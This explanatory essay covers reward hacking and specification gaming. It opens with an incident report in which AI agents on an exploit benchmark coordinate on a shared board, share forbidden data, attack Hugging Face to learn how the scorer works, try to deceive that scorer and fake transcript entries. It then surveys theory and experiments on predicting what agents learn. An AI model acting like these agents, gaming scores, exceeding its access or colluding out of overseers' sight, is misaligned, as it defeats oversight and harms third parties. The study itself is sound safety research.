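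The agents began cooperating within hours. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, an agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

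The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, and VETO to block a proposal. In one team, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not answering. A second agent, which had a copy, looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. Elsewhere the same rules were close to useless, as when one agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it.

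Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. No one wrote to the first, but the second started a convention that spread. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents new to the message board usually understood messages that look like gibberish to an outsider. METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Similarity seems to have helped these agents, since they could divide the work in writing, whereas four racing drones running copies of one policy collided because they all chose the same line.

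### A scorer that did not exist

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, they had also worked out answers that would have passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information that would help them fool it.

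OpenAI had not included any such check. The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks, but they spent days trying to deceive a scorer they had wrongly inferred from a paper. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, circled for points that the game did award. Designers of language-model agents also have to consider what the agents may have read about scoring, even if it is wrong.

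OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a somewhat different account, describing the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's interpretation fits the details better, because a stolen answer would have been of little use to agents that already had one. It still calls for some caution, because METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were all small tests.

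Both reports connect the behaviour to impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks. Either that estimate is too high, or models "solved" some of those tasks by another route.

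### Trained to score, or trained on people?

One explanation is that reinforcement learning taught the agents to pursue the score by whatever means worked. OpenAI's review of the research model's training supports this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Phan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model in deliberately vulnerable environments. The model later attacked outside systems in simulated tests to get a higher reward. These findings show that training can produce such behaviour, but they do not establish that it did so in July.

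However, the cooperation is hard to explain as agents pursuing their own scores. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would help the others learn about the scorer. In written reasoning quoted by METR, one agent called this altruistic because it would have finished before any results came in. Often, though, the agents were risking less than this suggests. Those recruiting for the experiments looked for agents with little budget left, and pressured agents that already expected disqualification by telling them they had nothing to lose. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before submitting, because it put the risk to its task at over 10 percent and the possible benefit at under 5 percent.

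The agents may have been imitating human teamwork. Their board had owners, deadlines, teams, recruiters and apologies, all of which occur in the text that language models learn from. Their speed is also consistent with imitation. They were assigning work within a day and, unlike the simulated footballers, did not have to discover the division of labour from scratch. But imitation alone does not explain why the behaviour changed during training. In one run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

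OpenAI's explanation is that its agents carried collaboration learned in one part of training into tasks where it was not intended. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, where helping other agents is useful. During other training tasks, some agents left notes in shared storage, as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began to collaborate through the same storage. In May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Training then reinforced such behaviour, so OpenAI had in effect trained a group of agents together without meaning to.

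On this account, the agents learned to help other agents in general, although the designers wanted them to help only through the official tool. This would also explain why an agent with its own task accepted assignments from a stranger. DeepMind's agent that kept following a partner to the wrong spheres failed in a similar way. The agents of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate because a partner could retaliate, but the published reports don't suggest that agents on the board faced a comparable penalty for refusing to help.

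The instructions and setting clearly mattered too. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, but the effect is consistent with CheatBench, where one short reminder cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating by a factor of 17. Still, the setting does not fully explain what happened. ExploitGym instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and METR reports that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part.

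The evidence is strongest for cheating, which increased after reinforcement learning in four pairs of models. The evidence for cooperation comes mostly from OpenAI's review of its own training runs. The most plausible explanation is that the agents learned the methods from human text, and reinforcement learning made them more likely to use those methods.

A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could save copies of one model before, during and after reinforcement learning, then put groups of each copy in a sealed simulation with the same impossible tasks. They would have to show every group the message board, because earlier copies might not find it on their own. If the copies from before reinforcement learning already organised themselves into teams, imitation would be enough to explain that part of the behaviour. If teamwork appeared only later, the researchers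 could train two further versions, one with the collaboration tool and one without. They could also tell some groups that nobody would score their work, to measure how much of the effort depends on a score.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it appeared suddenly. METR's work on the July incident did not cover these questions. METR also could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, so outside researchers would have to start with a different model.

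## Methods for predicting what an agent will learn

METR's reviewers read transcripts after the event to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Designers would rather predict an agent's behaviour before training starts. They can ask what the specification rewards most, which behaviours training will strengthen along the way, or what smaller and earlier agents did. These questions can lead to different predictions. For example, Reda and colleagues' walker with the largest survival bonus would have scored best by walking, but it learned to stand still.

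### Reading incentives off a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) predict behaviour from a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the agent's decision, one or more for the reward, and others for other relevant variables. Arrows show which variables directly affect others, and an arrow into the decision comes from something the agent observes.

One example is a system that picks posts for a reader and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the reader's opinions. The designers want the system to pick posts that suit the reader, without changing the reader's opinions to get more clicks.

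The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its influence on that variable changes the reward it can expect. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable X exactly when it contains a path

decision → … → X → … → reward

The reader's opinions lie on such a path, so some choice of numbers would create the incentive, though the real numbers may not. If the diagram is right, the absence of such a path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

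To remove this path, the researchers suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the reader's original preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives calm posts 30 clicks and inflammatory posts 25, but gives inflammatory posts 40 once they have made the reader angrier. A system rewarded for real clicks does better by showing inflammatory posts (40 clicks against 30), while one rewarded for predicted clicks does better by showing calm posts (30 against 25). This works only if the prediction leaves out how the posts change the reader.

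Other rules cover what an agent would gain from observing or setting a variable, and which variables its decision responds to. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which school a student attended, and the school affects the grade. An accurate predictor that observes the school therefore responds to race, even if it never observes race. Removing the school from its inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

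*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) aimed to define incentives that would be "predictive of agent behavior". *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) pointed out that the 2019 definition overstated agents' incentives because it included events that an agent cannot bring about.

A causal diagram of hide-and-seek would have correctly shown that both teams may want to control the boxes, because a seeker's actions affect where the boxes are, the boxes affect who can see whom, and that determines the reward. But the same causal path covers building a shelter, dismantling one and riding a box across the floor, so the diagram would not have distinguished between these behaviors. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that designers have to know the causal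 structure beforehand. Their proofs also cover only a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

A shaping reward can change which behaviour scores best. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote two researchers who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

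The slides explain a theorem from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). The paper is the source of the safe form of shaping that Murphy recommends, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Suppose the cyclist can ride round three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6. The table compares F with a simple bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal.

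| Move | Simple bonus | F at γ = 1 | F at γ = 0.9 | The same, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.70 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.16 |
| C to A | 0 | −6 | −6.0 | −4.86 |
| Whole loop | 6 | 0 | | 0.00 |

The simple bonus pays 6 points for every lap, while F pays nothing. Over any route of n moves, the intermediate potentials cancel:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

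With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the ride goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the cyclist started. Every policy's return from that place changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy rank first, unless the designers know more about the environment.

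The theorem concerns the best policy, not the one that training finds. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates of return already include the potentials. Safe shaping is therefore equivalent to choosing different initial estimates, which can speed up learning a great deal if they are good but cannot fix flaws in the original reward.

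### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Designers often use a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true reward, which measures what they actually want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

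Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 point per room. If the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy rises from 1 to 2 and the true reward falls from 3 to 2.5. If the kitchen is worth only 2, no switch can raise the proxy and lower the true reward, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

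That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room half the time, and training then raises the probability of cleaning the attic by 0.10 and lowers the probability of cleaning the kitchen by 0.06. The proxy reward rises by 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, but the true reward changes by 0.10 − 2 × 0.06 = −0.02. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing, so when the proxy and true rewards have different weights, a small change in those frequencies can usually raise one sum while lowering the other.

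The main theorem makes this general. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. An open set here is a group of policies whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without leaving the group. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract leaves out the equivalent pairs, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.)

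The set of all policies with fixed action probabilities in each state contains an open set. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score does too, so the theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. The theorem allows potential-based shaping because shaping produces an equivalent reward. For finite sets, however, such as all deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent.

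The theorem is nearly useless for predicting which proxies an agent will hack, though, because it classes almost all of them as hackable. These include the one-point-per-room proxy, even though a robot that fully maximises it cleans the whole house, as its owner wants. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to reach.

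*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a later, more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if the best policy under it does this. The house-cleaning proxy is not hackable under this definition, since no base policy can beat a robot that cleans every room. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is also closer to what people mean when they describe the boat's behaviour as a problem.

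### What reward strengthens along the way

All these results compare policies by their final scores. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, instead considers how reward changes an agent during training, by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Turner then asks whether the robot will seize the button once it learns that the button produces the reward.

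A robot that maximised reward would press a button that gave it reward. Turner expects that a robot trained to put rubbish in bins probably won't, because training has strengthened its decisions about rubbish but never any decision to press the button. A robot that wants rubbish in bins might also foresee that pressing the button would train it to want something else.

The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The boat in CoastRunners could have learned to circle without being such an agent, because training strengthened circling for scoring well, whether or not anything in the boat's network represented a score. The essay's claim is therefore compatible with specification gaming.

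Some algorithms are proven to reach the best policy for any reward. Turner argues that these proofs assume the learner explores everything thoroughly, which no agent in the real world could survive. A person doesn't have to cross the world for cocaine just because it would be very rewarding.

The mathematics of policy gradients shows how much the starting point matters. For a simple policy that chooses among a few behaviours, the expected change in its preference for behaviour a is proportional to

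π(a) · A(a)

where π(a) is how often it already tries the behaviour and A(a) is the advantage. A behaviour that it tries once in 100 attempts, with an advantage of 1, gets a push of 0.01. A trick that it stumbles on once in a million attempts, with an advantage of 300, gets a push of 0.0003. Early training therefore favours the modest behaviour by a factor of more than 30, although the trick is worth far more. This fits the long wait for box surfing, and also the agent that learned to collect keys.

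The essay's top comment raised the serious objection that an agent that understands the world well would do better by choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour pursuing reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said in the discussion that incomplete exploration could prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of training on human ratings, where an agent can almost always gain a little by working out what the rater will like. Richard Ngo, however, thought that agents might learn other goals before training had converged.

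Much of this disagreement depends on how often training includes cases in which the rewarded behaviour differs from the intended task, and how much those cases affect the agent's total reward. The same two factors determined whether agents in CoinRun learned to seek the coin. The answer therefore probably varies between agents, and designers would have to work it out for each training set-up.

In a note added in 2023, Turner wrote that the essay addresses policy gradient methods without a learned model of the environment. Turner had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. That exception now matters because OpenAI's agents had been trained on text about scoring before they were given any task, and they spent days trying to fool a scorer. This doesn't prove that they valued reward for its own sake, since people who mainly want to pass an exam also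 worry about the examiner. But if an agent can already reason about its score, training can strengthen that reasoning, which the rubbish robot lacked.

### Why weaker agents can mislead

Designers can predict what an agent will learn with less theory by training a small agent, watching what it does, and assuming that a stronger one will do the same thing better. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this assumption with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four environments.

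| Environment | What the true reward measures | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes and little acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid policy | Health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points, in one case with smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | Expected cost of treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights. Others substituted a different measure, such as average speed for commuting time, or measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers mainly varied the size of the policy network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. They also varied training time in Riverraid, the precision of the cars' acceleration in traffic, and the amount of random testing for infection in the Covid simulator.

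Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In one traffic task, the agent controls cars merging onto a busy road, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. With small networks, the agent's cars merged and slowed the others slightly, but with larger networks they stopped on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars on the main road drive at 20 metres per second if another car merges at that speed, and at 22 if it stays stopped on the slip road. Stopping raises the average speed of the 21 cars from 20 to about 20.95, even though the stopped car never joins the road.

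The change was abrupt, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen. The invented figures below give the best average speed a network of each size can reach with either tactic.

| Network | Merging | Stopping | Tactic that scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.0 | 19.4 | Merging |
| Medium | 20.2 | 20.1 | Merging |
| Large | 20.3 | 20.7 | Stopping |

The best score rises gradually, from 20.0 to 20.2 to 20.7. Commuting time improves slightly between the small and the medium network, then gets much worse. Extrapolating either trend would have missed the change. Scoring the stopping strategy separately at each network size would have shown it catching up, but only someone who already suspected the loophole would have thought to do this.

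Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward does little to predict what an agent will learn. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation early in training and in the policies with the highest proxy scores. It was usually positive and often high, even where the true reward suffered. Among the tasks they examined, only the merging task had a negative correlation.

The figure of five failures in nine depends on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks gave patients more insulin and lowered their medical risk. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the extra insulin costs more than it saves, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. A patient who could afford the insulin might call the same policy a success. The researchers also built the proxies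 to be flawed, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward formulas fail. The sudden shifts are a more useful finding, because even a few make extrapolation unsafe.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. One way to score a detector is the probability that it rates a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 50 percent. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks. The best detector on the Covid task scored 88 percent there but only 57 percent on a traffic task. Using a detector during training also teaches the policy to get past it.

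Work from 2026 gives some grounds for limited forecasts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming rose in all four pairs of language models they studied, but the size of the rise varied so much that someone who had seen three pairs could have guessed the direction of the fourth but hardly the amount. Brown and Young predicted maze agents' preferences for only one network design, so they did not test whether preferences change suddenly as networks grow.

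### A loophole built on purpose

In most of these cases, researchers found the gap first and tried to explain it later. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) builds the gap in from the start so that it can be measured. A robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward is 1 for each piece of dirt that reaches the bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug.

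Osei trained one agent on the sensor count and a second on the same count with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still carrying a piece when the episode ended. Both also received potential-based shaping for moving towards dirt or the bin. As expected, the shaping did not change which policy was best under the proxy, but that policy could still use the rug to cover dirt.

| | Sensor count alone | With penalty |
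|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstrations of honest cleaning | None | Half of every training batch |

An exact equation connects the quantities, where the cost counts each piece that the robot covers or is still carrying at the end:

gain in sensor count = pieces delivered + cost

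Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under the rug or in the robot's grip. If designers could cap the total number of pieces under the rug and in the grip at K, the number of deliveries would be at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode. Osei proved this bound but did not train an agent with a hard cap.

The equation also shows how much the penalty helped the second agent. With a penalty of 2, the agent's total reward before shaping and discounting is deliveries plus cost minus twice the cost, or deliveries minus cost. Osei correctly stresses that the agent never receives the true reward, but the penalty supplies nearly the same information.

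Discounting also creates a small gap in the objective, because the penalty for undelivered dirt arrives only at the end of the episode. With γ = 0.95, a robot that picks up a piece 20 steps before the end and keeps it gains 1 point immediately, while the later 2-point penalty is discounted to 2 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.72. Delivering the piece would be better, but keeping it still scores higher than leaving it on the floor.

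The second agent may have done just that. It covered nothing, yet its reported cost is 1, so it must have finished still holding a piece, although the text says it abandoned none. The first agent's figures are also slightly off, because the grid starts with 20 clean cells and a count of 23 is a gain of 3, not the reported 2. A third piece that it picked up and never delivered would explain the difference.

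The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second agent also trained for longer and had demonstrations. In an earlier version, performance fell back towards the first agent's as new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations mattered a lot. The experiments all used the same layout.

Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can learn to exploit a proxy without anyone pointing it to the loophole, and it lets designers check a remedy against known exploits. It does not test the remedy against exploits missing from the list. If the robot could also cover the sensor's lens, the count would rise while both deliveries and cost stayed at zero, and the equation would fail without the penalty registering it.

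### Which forecasts hold up

| Question | Incentives | Learning process | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a loophole exist? | Almost always, and a diagram can show which variables it may involve | Only if someone has already thought of it | Yes, once an agent has used it |
| Will training find it? | Cannot tell | More likely if early agents stumble on it often | Yes, for agents like those tested |
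| When? | Cannot tell | A rough order, with common behaviours first | Unreliable across a sudden shift |
| In what form? | The variable, but not the method | Often something that regularly accompanies reward | Precisely, but only for the agents tested |

Reasoning from incentives has failed even for people who knew the whole specification. Baker and colleagues wrote the rules of hide-and-seek, yet they wrongly expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Such reasoning can also predict behaviour that training never produces. For example, it predicts that Reda and colleagues' walker would learn to walk, but the walker stayed motionless.

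Reasoning about the learning process is much more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. To use the formula above, a designer needs to know how often an untrained agent will find a trick by chance, and nobody can know this for a trick they haven't imagined. Rules of thumb also don't carry over well to new settings, as the conflicting results on colour and shape showed.

Trials have been the best method for predicting the details of what an agent will learn, but the worst for anticipating surprising behavior. Adversarial testing, counterfactual policy divergence and the search for high-regret levels can make trials more thorough, but they all require an existing policy. The repairs to KataGo also showed that a policy can pass one such test and still lose to the next attacker.

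The approaches are more useful together. A diagram can suggest which variables to watch, and a designer can then hand-write a crude policy that exploits one of them, as Osei did with the rug before training any agent. Scoring that policy under the proxy takes minutes. If it scores higher than the intended behaviour, the loophole is real, and small training runs can show how often agents come close to exploiting it.
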